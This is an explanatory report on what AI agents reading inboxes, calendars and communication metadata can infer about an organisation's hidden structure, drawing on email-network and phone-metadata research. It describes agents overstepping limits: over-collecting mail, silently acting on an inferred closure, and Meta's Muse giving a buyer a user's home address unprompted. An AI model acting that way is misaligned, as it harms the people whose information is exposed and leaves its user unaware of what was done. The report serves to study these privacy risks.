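# Evaluating what AI agents can infer about hidden structure from partial access to communications

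## What is the risk when an agent reads an inbox?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as mail search or file access, to carry out a task over several steps. Companies and private users now connect agents to their mail, calendars and shared documents to answer questions, draft replies and prepare meetings. An agent with that access can also make inferences, which are conclusions that no single source states, such as who really reports to whom, which team is about to close, or who sent an anonymous complaint.

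An organisation's hidden structure consists of the relationships, roles, groups and plans that exist in it but do not appear in anything the agent can read. Agents usually have only partial access, such as some of the mailboxes, a few months of mail, or only the metadata (the record of who contacted whom, when and how often, without the content). Aggregation risk is the risk that individually harmless items reveal something sensitive when someone combines them. American lawyers argued about this long before language models existed, under the name mosaic theory, which claims that a collection of facts can deserve protection that no single fact in it deserves.

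### How an agent gets at the mail

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, describes the basic agent loop, in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. Many of an office agent's actions are searches.

Anthropic's model Claude, for example, can connect to a Gmail account. The user signs in to Google and grants permission; in a company, an owner of the Claude account has to switch the connection on first. Anthropic says Claude can then use tools that include searching mail threads, opening a thread, replying, forwarding and sending. Suppose the user asks when the auditors are coming. Claude writes a search query, reads the results, opens a thread or two, perhaps searches again for a name it found there, and answers. The user sees the answer and some links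 to sources, but does not usually watch each step.

According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can access only what the user's own Google account can access, and by default it asks for approval before sending anything. It can read only the metadata of Gmail attachments, though it can read PDFs and Office files in Google Drive. Anthropic also promises that Claude "retrieves the minimum information needed", but this describes the company's intent, and only testing can show how closely a model follows it.

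Some agents work without being prompted. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Between conversations, a dot can review its connected apps in read-only mode (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026). Dots were at first available only on more expensive plans, but OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

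A single connection can also now give an agent access to more kinds of data. Microsoft says developers used to connect an agent to one mailbox, calendar or document library at a time, with separate consent for each. Its newer Work IQ, a software layer beneath the Copilot assistant, gives an agent access to mail, calendar, meetings and files through a single connector.

Memory also lets an agent use things it read or concluded weeks ago. In *A closer look at Work IQ*, Patton (2026) writes that Copilot stores what users tell it to remember and infers lasting "insights" from their chat history. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT does not automatically delete old chats, saved files or memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. An agent could therefore keep a conclusion about a colleague after losing access to the emails it was based on.

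An agent that reads someone's inbox reads messages that other people sent, as the privacy researcher Veronica Rivera told the Associated Press reporter Grantham-Philips (2026) for *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. A colleague who sent some of those messages may never have agreed to let an agent read them.

### A firm with eight departments

An imaginary firm has eight departments: sales, marketing, finance, purchasing, engineering, testing, repairs and customer support. It is January, and the directors have told the staff that they will close one department in the summer and will name it in March. Dana, who runs the office, has an agent that can read her mailbox, the shared calendars and the staff directory. It cannot read the directors' mail, where the department is already named.

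Four items lie within its reach.

| What the agent can read | What it can check this against | Departments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that personnel has paused a job advertisement for a junior technician | The directory: three departments employ technicians | Engineering, testing, repairs |
| A question to Dana from the finance director about the notice period on the Mill Street lease | The directory: four departments work at Mill Street | Purchasing, testing, repairs, customer support |
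| Eleven half-hour meetings in one week between the head of personnel and staff whose names the calendar hides | The directory: three departments have eleven members | Sales, finance, repairs |
| A two-hour entry in the company lawyer's calendar, marked "employment contracts" | The date: one day before the first of the eleven meetings | All eight |

None of these items names a department, and Dana is allowed to read all of them. But the paused advertisement narrows eight possible departments to three, the lease question narrows those to two (testing and repairs), and the number of meetings leaves only repairs. The lawyer's entry makes the eleven meetings look less like annual appraisals and more like conversations about people's jobs. That is the reason to connect the meetings with the closure, although the entry itself doesn't rule out any department.

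This is a good inference, but it may well be wrong. Suppose repairs is moving to a bigger workshop across town, and the department about to close is customer support. Personnel paused the advertisement because the place of work will change. The finance director asked about the lease because repairs is leaving the building. The lawyer is redrafting contracts to show the new address, and the head of personnel is asking eleven people how they will get to work. Dana's agent can read exactly the same items as before, but the ground truth, the verified answer a tester would use to score the inference, is different.

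Before any clues, repairs has a one in eight chance (0.125) of being the department that closes. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that repairs moves if another department closes. The probability that another department closes and repairs moves is then 7/8 × 1/10, or 0.0875. If a closure and a move would leave the same four traces, the traces do not change the odds of a closure against a move, which stay at ten to seven. On these made-up numbers, the agent should be about 59 per cent confident that repairs will close, and less if there are other innocent explanations. More clues of the same kind, such as an order for packing crates, would not help, because they would be expected in either case. An order for new workbenches would help a great deal, because it would fit a move but not a closure.

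*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists mistakes that Google has seen or expects when its Gemini model draws on a user's mail and photos. The model may take a confirmation email as proof that someone attended an event, when they later cancelled. It may conclude from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It can also mistake a mother for a grandmother. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) adds a father who doesn't love golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because his son plays. Google gives no rates for these errors, but the examples show that the missing fact is often something nobody would bother to write down.

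### Reading, inferring, telling and acting

Suppose Dana asks the agent to book each department a day of first-aid training in the autumn. The agent needs a list of departments and the room calendar. Four things can go wrong, and people often confuse them.

The agent might open the lease thread and the lawyer's calendar as well. That is over-collection, which means reading more than the task requires, even if the agent concludes nothing from what it read. If the agent concludes that repairs will close, it has made an inference. If it then writes to the other heads of department that repairs will not need a training day because it is closing, that is disclosure, which means passing on information, whether read or inferred, to someone else. Or it might book seven days instead of eight without telling anyone. This is action on an inference, and it is the easiest of the four to miss because no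 message mentions a closure. If repairs was only moving, eleven people would lose their training and nobody would know why.

Public alarm tends to be about disclosure. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns that her job ends in February, because Copilot has found a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". The file states the fact, so Copilot doesn't have to infer it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells agent monitoring and Bargury gave no figures, so his account is evidence that such leaks happen but weak evidence of how often.

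In Toronto, Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb had entered the address in his Marketplace profile, so Muse did not have to deduce it. He had also granted "always allow" permissions without realising how far they went.

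The distinction matters because different safeguards address different problems. Narrower search tools reduce over-collection. A rule that the user must approve outgoing messages would have caught Muse's disclosure. Neither does much about an inference that an agent draws silently from mail it had good reason to open. This is inferential overreach when the task does not require the conclusion and neither the user nor the people concerned have authorised it. The line is fairly clear for Dana's training days, but much less clear for an always-on agent that reviews connected apps unprompted, because there may be no task to measure the conclusion against.

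### Why permission to read does not settle the matter

Vendors usually promise that an agent sees only what its user is allowed to see. Microsoft's *Work IQ* page describes every response as "permission-trimmed", and Anthropic makes a similar commitment for Claude. This protection keeps Dana's agent out of the directors' mail.

But it works only as well as the permissions do, and companies are often careless with them. John notes that many employees can open far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company or group access that nobody has reviewed in years. The firm with eight departments would still have its problem if every permission were correct. Dana can read the lease thread because she looks after the buildings, and the calendars because she books the rooms. Nobody decided that she may know which department will close, and nobody could have set a permission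 on that conclusion, because no file she can open contains it until the agent writes it down.

Lahjouji and Colaco identify the same gap: responses that each comply with a policy can together disclose something that none of them discloses alone. They call this compositional leakage, and use "inference" only for what someone can deduce from a single response. They consider compositional leakage the risk most specific to agents, and the one that controls on individual steps address least.

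Dana could have worked it out herself, and a sharp office manager probably would have. Firms do not usually forbid their staff to make such inferences, but agents reduce the effort required. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that enough friction would deter curious people, whereas agents do not tire or get frustrated. Dana would have needed a suspicion, a free afternoon and a reason to count the members of each department. An agent can do the same work while handling another task, for any employee with similar access.

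Whether the conclusion is improper depends on who learns it and what they do with it, not on how little effort it took to reach. Dana's use of it to plan desks for the autumn seems proper, but a rumour that reaches the repair staff before their manager has spoken to them does not. One way to distinguish such cases is contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Regulators have begun to look for other ways.

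Forbidding agents to combine information from different sources would remove much of what people want from an assistant, though it would be the simplest rule. When Woodward, who works at Google, asked Gemini for his minivan's tyre size, it also suggested all-weather tyres, because his photos showed family road trips to Oklahoma. Patton presents Copilot's ability to learn who people "work with and for" as a strength of Work IQ. Microsoft markets the recovery of hidden structure as a feature, saying that its systems can pick out a project's key people from meeting activity and find "meaningful connections that previously were hidden". In the invented firm, the agent that guesses about repairs could equally warn Dana that the deadline for giving notice on the lease falls three weeks before the directors next meet. She would be grateful for the warning, which the agent would have worked out in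 the same way, by combining a mail thread with a calendar.

According to Woodward, Google aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as a user's health, though Gemini will discuss the subject if the user raises it. A similar rule might stop Dana's agent from volunteering its guess about repairs, but anyone with the same access could still ask which department is going to close.

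## What does a record of who emailed whom reveal?

Dana's agent could read the notices and calendar entries it combined. Suppose it could read no messages, only the mail server's log, which lists each message's sender, recipients and time. Researchers have been identifying teams and managers from such logs since the early 2000s, usually with everyone's mail in the log. A full log is the easiest case, because an agent that sees only a few mailboxes has far less information.

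### From a log to a graph

The usual first step is to turn the log into a graph, where each person is a point, called a node, and a line, called a tie, joins two people who have written to each other. Ties can have a direction, from sender to recipient, and a weight, such as the number of messages.

Measuring the strength of a tie between two people involves choices that affect the result. Nurek and Michalski (2020), in *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, weight a tie by the share of the sender's messages that go to that recipient. Hardin, Sarkis and URC (2014), in *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus*, count a direct message as 1 and a copied one as 1/√(1+n), where n is the number of people in the copy line, so a message copied to three people counts as half a message to each. They chose this formula in a discussion with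 their students and say another group might choose differently.

Many analysts also require a minimum number of messages before they count two people as connected. In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman studied HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm. They set the minimum at 30 messages exchanged in just under three months, with at least five sent by each person to the other.

Here is an invented three-month log for six people in Dana's firm, with that rule applied.

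| Pair | Messages each way | Tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bilal | 41 and 38 | Yes |
| Ann and Chloe | 27 and 33 | Yes |
| Bilal and Chloe | 52 and 40 | Yes |
| Chloe and Erik | 24 and 19 | Yes |
| Chloe and Farah | 16 and 21 | Yes |
| Erik and Farah | 45 and 50 | Yes |
| Erik and George | 22 and 71 | Yes |
| Farah and George | 30 and 66 | Yes |
| George and Ann | 60 and 0 | No |
| George and Bilal | 60 and 0 | No |
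| George and Chloe | 60 and 2 | No |
| Ann and Erik | 3 and 4 | No |

George sends the other five a rota every working day. If a single message counted as a tie, he would have ties to everyone and would look like one of the best-connected people in the firm. The rule requiring five messages each way removes his ties to Ann, Bilal and Chloe, who rarely reply.

### Finding two groups by hand

A person's degree is the number of people they have ties with. Chloe has a degree of four, Erik and Farah have three, and the others have two.

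Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest chains of ties between other people. Each pair of other people adds 1 to the person's score if the only shortest chain between them passes through that person. If a pair has several equally short chains, it adds the fraction of them that pass through the person. In symbols, the betweenness of person v is the sum, over all pairs of other people s and t, of σ(s,t,v)/σ(s,t), where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest chains between s and t and σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v.

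Chloe links the two sides, because Ann and Bilal can reach Erik, Farah and George only through her. That makes two times three chains, so her betweenness is 6. Ann, Bilal and Chloe can each reach George equally well through Erik or Farah, so Erik and Farah each get half the credit for those three chains, or 1.5. Ann, Bilal and George get zero.

We can find the groups without reading any messages or the staff directory by doing the same count for ties instead of people. The tie between Chloe and Erik carries the three chains that run from Ann, Bilal and Chloe to Erik, plus half of the three that run to George, which makes 4.5. Chloe's tie to Farah also carries 4.5, and no other tie carries more than 4. If we delete the tie between Chloe and Erik and count again, all nine chains from Ann, Bilal and Chloe to Erik, Farah and George run through the tie between Chloe and Farah. Deleting that tie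 too splits the graph into those two groups of three.

This kind of analysis, called community detection, needs a rule for when to stop deleting ties. Tyler and colleagues treat any piece of the graph with fewer than six people as a single community. They leave a larger piece whole if no tie in it carries more than N−1 chains, where N is the number of people in it. A tie to someone with no other contacts carries exactly N−1 chains, so a tie that carries fewer isn't evidence of a second group. By that rule our six people are one community, because no tie among them carries more than 4.5 chains and N−1 is 5. But a few emails can change the result. If Chloe and Farah had exchanged eight fewer messages, they would have no tie, Chloe's tie to Erik would carry all nine chains, and the same rule would find two communities.

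### The test at HP Labs

Tyler and colleagues began with 878,765 logged emails from November 2002 to February 2003. They dropped mail to or from outside addresses, and messages to more than ten recipients, which were often announcements. That left 185,773 emails among 485 employees. The threshold reduced these to a graph of 367 people and 1,110 ties. Because the order of deletion matters, they ran the procedure 50 times with some randomness and recorded how often each person was placed in each community. This took about two hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

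The method found 66 communities, with 8.4 members on average. In 49 of them, every member belonged to the same lab or unit in the company directory. Random groups of eight would almost never do that in an organisation with several units, so the communities clearly reflected real structure. The other 17 are more relevant to hidden structure because they did not appear in the directory. One was a printer project involving three people from different labs, and another was a discussion group on multimedia networking.

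To check the results, Tyler and colleagues interviewed 16 people from seven of the communities. All 16 agreed that their group reflected reality. But the interviewers showed people a list of colleagues and asked whether it made sense, which encourages them to say yes. They did not try a scrambled list for comparison. The detailed answers are better evidence. Nine of the 16 said nobody was missing, and ten said everyone on the list belonged. Most of the others named just one mistake.

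Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (2014), in *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, ran community detection on two weeks of email within one research group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. They found two communities that roughly matched two older groups, which managers had recently merged to form this one. The email records therefore revealed a division that no longer appeared on the official organization chart.

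Tyler and colleagues also looked for leaders. They drew the HP Labs graph with an algorithm that treats ties as springs and makes all the nodes repel each other, so well-connected people end up near the middle. The algorithm had no information about rank. The 23 people nearest the centre were on average 2.05 steps below the lab director, and the next 71 averaged 3.43 steps below. The pattern was weaker further out, where the average rose to 4.01 steps and then fell to 3.66 among the 51 people at the edge. Starting in the middle would help someone find senior staff, but they could not tell from a person's position alone whether that person manages anyone.

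### Guessing who is a manager

Most attempts to predict rank from email use messages from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released the messages while investigating the company. Nurek and Michalski compared Enron with a Polish manufacturer, for which they had nine months of metadata and the real hierarchy. They trained several standard classifiers on each person's degree, betweenness and similar measures, along with habits such as weekend work and how much the person's contacts changed from month to month.

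Their score is the macro-averaged F1. For each rank, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of people labelled with that rank who hold it, and recall is the share of people holding that rank whom the classifier finds. The macro average weights every rank equally, however few people hold it.

| Company | Ranks to tell apart | Random labels | Best trained classifier |
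|---|---|---|---|
| Polish manufacturer | 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Polish manufacturer | 3 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Enron | 2 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Enron | 3 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Another way to guess is to label everybody an ordinary employee. At the manufacturer, this would be right 87 per cent of the time, because 134 of the 154 clerical staff were ordinary employees, but it would find no managers. It would score about 0.47 with two ranks and 0.31 with three. So the classifiers could separate managers from ordinary employees fairly well, but telling senior from junior managers at the manufacturer was much harder, with only 12 examples of one and 8 of the other to learn from.

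Even these scores are probably a little too high. Each is the best of many runs with different settings, and Nurek and Michalski calculated the network measures before they divided people into training and test groups, a weakness they acknowledge. The classifiers also needed to train on colleagues whose rank was already known. An outsider with only the email log would not have those labels, although an agent with a staff directory or some email signatures might.

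Nurek and Michalski tried a second method, which starts with some employees' known ranks and uses email ties to infer the others. It did better than the trained classifiers at the manufacturer even when more than half of the ranks were unknown, but at Enron only when more than 70 per cent were known.

### Drawing the whole chart

Working out who reports to whom is harder still. *Detecting Hierarchical Ties Using Link-Analysis Ranking at Different Levels of Time Granularity* (2017) aims to do this for Enron, using 155 addresses, 146 of which belong to people with a known direct superior. Picking one of the other addresses at random would find the right boss about once in 154 tries.

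Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, had much better data. They used Microsoft's records of its staff's reporting lines and a count of 95.5 million emails from May 2019. After cleaning, the data covered about 197,000 people in 88 teams, each headed by someone two steps below the chief executive.

People were more likely to email colleagues who were close to them in the organisation chart. On average, 9.1 per cent of pairs within a team exchanged at least one email that month, compared with 0.2 per cent of pairs in different teams. The amount of email also fell steeply as the number of reporting steps between two people grew. Yet most pairs who emailed each other were in different teams, because everyone has far more colleagues outside their team than in it. Contact between two people is therefore weak evidence that they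 work in the same team, and inferring more requires a pattern of contacts.

Josephs and colleagues then tested whether the organization chart could be reconstructed from the email. They tried two published methods on 72 of the teams, leaving out those with more than 3,000 members. One method assumes that people write to each other less the further apart they are in the hierarchy. The other assumes that senior people seldom write to juniors, and looks for the ranking that best fits this. The baseline was a minimum spanning tree, which connects everyone without loops, using the ties with the fewest messages where possible. This is an odd choice for inferring who works for whom, because people write most to those just above and below them.

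Neither published method consistently beat the baseline. The best results came from a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the heaviest ties and makes no assumptions about how management works. The tree recovered the top of the hierarchy better than the lower levels. The assumption about senior people was one reason the published methods did poorly, because by one measure about as much mail went up the chart as down.

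At Microsoft, email patterns correlate strongly with the company's hierarchy, but the standard methods still could not reliably infer the hierarchy from email. This important negative result is a reason to be suspicious of an agent that confidently presents a reporting chart based on message counts.

### Assistants, announcements and influence

At Los Alamos, 17 of the 20 units with the highest betweenness were operations units, such as safety and building services. Sims and colleagues think this is probably because those units serve nearly everyone else. In one small research group, the two managers had the highest betweenness, followed by a technical support worker. In a larger group, administrative assistants and seminar organisers were about as central as the managers.

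Assistants often write on a manager's behalf, so some of the manager's mail appears under another name. Nurek and Michalski give this as one reason why managers at the Polish company were not always central, and suggest that managers may also prefer other ways of communicating. Email addresses also don't match people one to one. The Los Alamos log had about 32,000 addresses, roughly three times the number of employees, because many people had several and some belonged to software services.

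Mass mailings make senders appear connected to people they may never have met. Tyler and colleagues could leave out messages with long recipient lists, but Josephs and colleagues couldn't because they had only monthly totals for each pair. A few accounts in their Microsoft data wrote to tens of thousands of people. Josephs and colleagues found more mail between very senior and very junior staff than their distance in the hierarchy would predict, and suggest that people make direct contact across levels. Announcements to all staff could produce the same pattern.

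Even an error-free graph of who emailed whom would not reliably show employees' rank. Hardin and colleagues ranked 156 Enron employees by six measures of centrality and listed the top ten for each. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, and Greg Whalley, the president, each appear on only one list, in seventh and eighth place respectively. Jeff Dasovich, the director for state government affairs, appears on five. Lawyers fill 25 of the 60 places. Hardin and colleagues conclude that the measures capture people's function in the email network more than their managerial importance.

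Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the question. If Dana asks who knows about the lease, the most connected person may be a better answer than the most senior, but that answer could be badly wrong if she asks who can sign it. A test therefore needs separate ground truth for rank and for influence. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025), a study of Microsoft's communications, measures seniority separately from a worker's relative importance.

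On average, email records do reflect rank. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) covers 23,741 participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and publishes who holds which role. People at higher levels received a larger share of the mail and started more exchanges, and more messages went up the hierarchy than down. This is useful confirmation because the official roles are known, though participants in an open standards body may not behave like employees with a boss.

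### The trouble with Enron

Nobody has ever officially confirmed Enron's hierarchy, and the job titles that studies use as ground truth come from partial reconstructions by other researchers. Nurek and Michalski merged seven levels into three and assumed that nobody changed position over a period of more than three years. When a classifier's prediction differs from the label, it is not always clear which is wrong.

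Hardin and colleagues found that some mailboxes held the mail of several people with similar names, while other people's mail was split between two mailboxes, so they ignored the folders and used the sender and recipient fields.

Enron is also an odd company to generalise from. Josephs and colleagues point out that the corpus covers only 158 employees, mostly in upper management, at a collapsing firm. They cite Diesner and Carley, who argued that staff wrote more to people in different formal positions during the crisis than before it. *OrgForge* (2026), which generates artificial company records for tests, calls Enron a "singular, pathological organizational context" and notes that the emails are two decades old.

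Researchers still use the Enron corpus because so few companies publish their email. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, starts from this corpus. It leaves out the original message texts but keeps public names, roles and working relationships, and adds invented calendar events and contacts. Keeping the real details may be fine for testing whether an agent can schedule a meeting, but it creates a new problem for testing inference, because a language model's training data probably included text about Enron's executives. If the model names someone who worked for Jeff Skilling, the former chief executive, it may be recalling that from training rather than inferring it.

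### Newer methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds neural networks and often the text of messages. *Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* (2025) looks for people who could replace a departing employee. It builds one graph from who works with whom and another from how similar their tasks are, then trains a neural network to combine them. The best version placed a suitable match among its first 100 suggestions 40.9 per cent of the time, significantly more often than a simpler scoring formula did. The researchers had no record of who would have been a good replacement, so they used job titles, roles and levels as a proxy for suitability.

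The weight the network gave each graph varied by job. It relied more on patterns of contact for sales and marketing jobs, and balanced contact and content for research jobs. The same work cites a 2017 finding by Gloor and colleagues that managers often become less central in email traffic before they resign. If that holds elsewhere, someone could infer from a log that a manager plans to resign before the manager has told anybody, although a long holiday or a change of project might look similar.

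Newer work on community detection often uses email from a large European research institute, with 1,005 people in 42 departments. *Community Detection using the Edge Laplacian Dynamics vis-a-vis Ricci Flow* (2026) and *Sender–Receiver Community Detection in Directed Networks via Node-Role-Constrained Edge Clustering* (2026) both include it among their test networks. The second paper's most successful method on this email gives each person one role as a sender and another as a recipient. It forms groups without using the department labels, and the later comparison with those labels is called "metadata agreement". The name is sensible because a real group need not match a department, as the printer project at HP Labs shows.

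*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) uses roles recovered from email as input to a simulation. It derives a professional profile for each of 149 Enron employees from their past activity, and AI agents then play those employees. Newer methods may well recover more than older ones did, but checking what they infer still requires a company whose real structure someone has documented.

### Telephone records

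Inside a company, metadata mostly points to work relationships. It becomes more personal when the other party is a doctor, a gun shop or a church. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published a study of telephone metadata. The American government's collection of this data had become the subject of court cases. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) describes how 823 volunteers installed an app that sent the researchers their call and text logs. The logs held numbers, times and lengths, but no recordings or message texts.

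The researchers first had to find out whose phone numbers these were. They matched 32 per cent of 30,000 randomly chosen numbers to a person or business through Facebook, Yelp and Google Places. With 70 minutes of Google searches and a $19.95 public records service, they identified 82 per cent. Seventy minutes is not enough to look up thousands of numbers, so the higher figure presumably comes from a smaller sample.

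They could also pick out a volunteer's romantic partner with 80 per cent accuracy from the volume of calls, using relationship statuses on Facebook as ground truth. The volunteers' logs contained 62,229 different numbers, or about 76 for each volunteer, so a random pick would be right only about 1 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the volunteer has a partner. In *MetaPhone*, an early report from the project, Mayer and Mutchler (2013) treated whether someone is in a relationship as a separate question, and found it much harder than picking the right number.

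Mayer and Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata*, looked for sensitive facts among the first 546 participants. They found that 57 per cent had been in contact with a health service, 10 per cent with a legal service and 7 per cent with a firearms business. They then guessed each person's religion from the religious organisations they called most, and were right for 11 of the 15 people they could check, or 73 per cent. With only 15 people, the true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 92 per cent. If most of the 15 shared one religion, always guessing that religion might have done just as well.

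Mayer and Mutchler's most striking cases came from combinations of calls. One participant spoke to cardiologists, a laboratory and a pharmacy, and also called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a shop that specialises in a type of semi-automatic rifle, and then a manufacturer of those rifles. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership from public sources. Within three weeks, a third participant contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling cannabis accessories. The obvious inference is that this person was starting to grow marijuana, but the researchers decided not to ask, so it remains unconfirmed. These cases therefore don't show how often such inferences are wrong.

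Boing Boing (2016) quotes the Stanford researchers describing their data as "small and unrepresentative". The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole population, but the two confirmed cases are enough to show that metadata can reveal that someone has a medical condition or owns a gun.

Office mail carries the same risk once the log includes outside addresses. At Los Alamos, Sims and colleagues could see from the email domains alone that the technical programme offices had unusually close contact with government bodies. Tyler and colleagues excluded outside mail from the HP Labs study, partly for privacy. Anyone with the full log could have seen which employees wrote to a clinic, a recruiter or a union.

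## How much can be inferred when most messages are out of sight?

An agent that can open only one person's mailbox sees a message between two other people only if someone copied or forwarded it there. We can roughly estimate how much the agent misses with a simple probability calculation.

### How much a few mailboxes show

Suppose an agent can open a random share p of a company's mailboxes. It misses a message between two people only if both their mailboxes are closed, which has probability (1 − p)². The agent can therefore see 1 − (1 − p)² of all two-person exchanges. It is more likely to see messages among larger groups, because it needs access to only one participant's mailbox.

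| Mailboxes open | Two-person exchanges visible | Five-person exchanges visible | Two-person exchanges visible for someone whose own mailbox is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 10% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 50% |

In *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (2018), Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues proved the two-person formula for a network of any shape, as well as the rule behind the last column. An agent that can read a tenth of the mailboxes sees almost a fifth of the firm's two-person mail, but only a tenth of the mail of a director who keeps her own mailbox closed.

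These figures are averages, and one well-placed mailbox can show far more. The log of six people in Dana's firm contained eight ties. Chloe's mailbox shows half of them and Ann's shows a quarter, while the average across all six mailboxes is a third. Radaelli and colleagues assumed random access because they had in mind malicious apps and phishing, which hit people more or less at random. An office agent's access depends on its user's job, so an agent working for a personnel manager or a help desk may see much more than the formula predicts.

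Coverage also grows quickly if the observer can open the records of everyone the initially observed people contacted. American intelligence agencies could once collect phone records up to three steps from a suspect, a limit later reduced to two. Radaelli and colleagues tested the two-step rule on a month of calls and texts among 1.4 million customers of a phone company. An observer starting from a random 1 per cent of customers would see 46 per cent of all ties in the network, and on average 36 per cent of the ties of someone outside that 1 per cent. People with very many contacts raised these figures, while tight circles of friends lowered them, because a friend's friends are often people the observer has already reached.

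A single inbox gives an incomplete and distorted picture of who communicates with whom. In the full log, Erik and Farah exchanged 95 messages with each other, and George's betweenness was zero. But George's inbox holds only his own exchanges with them and the rota he sends to everybody, so he looks like their go-between. Inboxes also over-represent well-connected people, since someone who writes to 200 colleagues appears in 200 inboxes.

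### Guessing a tie from shared contacts

Link prediction means estimating which pairs of people have a tie that the data does not show. The simplest methods assume that two people with many contacts in common probably know each other. One such method, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of contacts two people share by the total number of distinct contacts they have between them. This stops people with huge contact lists from appearing close to everyone.

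Suppose the agent can open only Chloe's and George's mailboxes. It sees Chloe's ties to Ann, Bilal, Erik and Farah, and George's ties to Erik and Farah. It has no direct evidence about the remaining six pairs.

| Unseen pair | Visible contacts in common | Visible contacts of either | Jaccard coefficient | Tie in the full log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik and Farah | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Ann and Bilal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
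| Ann and Erik | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Ann and Farah | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Bilal and Erik | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Bilal and Farah | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | No |

Researchers usually score such rankings by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real tie ranks above a randomly chosen pair with no tie. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, comparing each of the two real ties with each of the four false pairs gives eight comparisons. Counting shared contacts ranks Erik and Farah above all four false pairs but Ann and Bilal only level with them. Each level comparison counts as half, so the score is six out of eight, or 0.75. The Jaccard coefficient ranks both real ties above all four false pairs, so its AUC is 1.

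If only Chloe's mailbox were open, the method would do no better than chance. Ann, Bilal, Erik and Farah would each have one visible contact, Chloe, so all six pairs would score the same and the AUC would fall to 0.5. The same would happen with any single mailbox, because everyone in it shares its owner as a contact. To tell the pairs apart, an agent would need more information, such as the copy lines, the text of the messages or a second mailbox.

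Larger tests suggest that the approach can work when many people share their contacts. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) tested whether data from a social network could be used to predict which people outside it know each other. They took Facebook friendships at five American universities, treated some students as non-members, and hid the ties between them. Their classifier used shared contacts, the Jaccard coefficient and the ties among the two people's contacts. They trained it on four universities and tested it on the fifth, which is harder and more realistic than training on part of the same network.

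The predictions were considerably better than guessing, and they improved as more students were members and more members uploaded their address books. But Horvát and colleagues considered only pairs of non-members who had at least one member contact in common. The people they treated as non-members were actually Facebook users, so the test assumes that people who don't join have similar friendships to people who do.

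### Groups within groups

Two people who share a contact don't necessarily communicate with each other. For example, two applicants for the same job both write to the personnel department, but they have probably never met. Clauset, Moore and Newman (2008), in *Hierarchical structure and the prediction of missing links in networks*, give an example from ecology, where predators often share prey but rarely eat each other. Their model can represent both this pattern and the one in which those who share contacts tend to be linked. "Hierarchical" means that the model divides people into groups within groups, not that it shows who manages whom.

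The model starts with a tree that splits everyone into two branches, then splits each branch again until each person is alone. If a split has E ties among the N possible pairs of one person on the left and one on the right, the probability of a tie between such a pair is p = E/N, and the split contributes p^E × (1 − p)^(N−E) to the likelihood of the tree. The product of these contributions over all splits measures how well the tree fits the visible ties.

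In this version of the six-person example, all eight ties are visible. One tree first separates Ann, Bilal and Chloe from Erik, Farah and George. Two of the nine possible ties across that split exist, so the tree's likelihood is (2/9)² × (7/9)⁷, or 0.0085. Another tree first separates Chloe from the other five, and then Ann and Bilal from Erik, Farah and George. Chloe has ties to four of the five, so this tree's likelihood is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.082. At every split after the first in both trees, either all or none of the possible ties exist, so those splits don't change the likelihood.

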